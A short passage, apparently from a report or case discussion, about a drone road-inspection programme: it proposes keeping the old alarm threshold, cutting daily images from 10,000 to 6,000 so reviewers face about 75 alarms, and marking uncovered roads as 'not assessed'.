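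The owners should then reject the change, unless the authority accepts the weaker claims. They could keep the old threshold and have the drones take 6,000 images a day instead of 10,000. Ordinary alarms would fall to about 35 a day, and even with alarms at 40 other sites, the reviewers would have 75 items to check. Roads the drones no longer cover would appear on the map as "not assessed".
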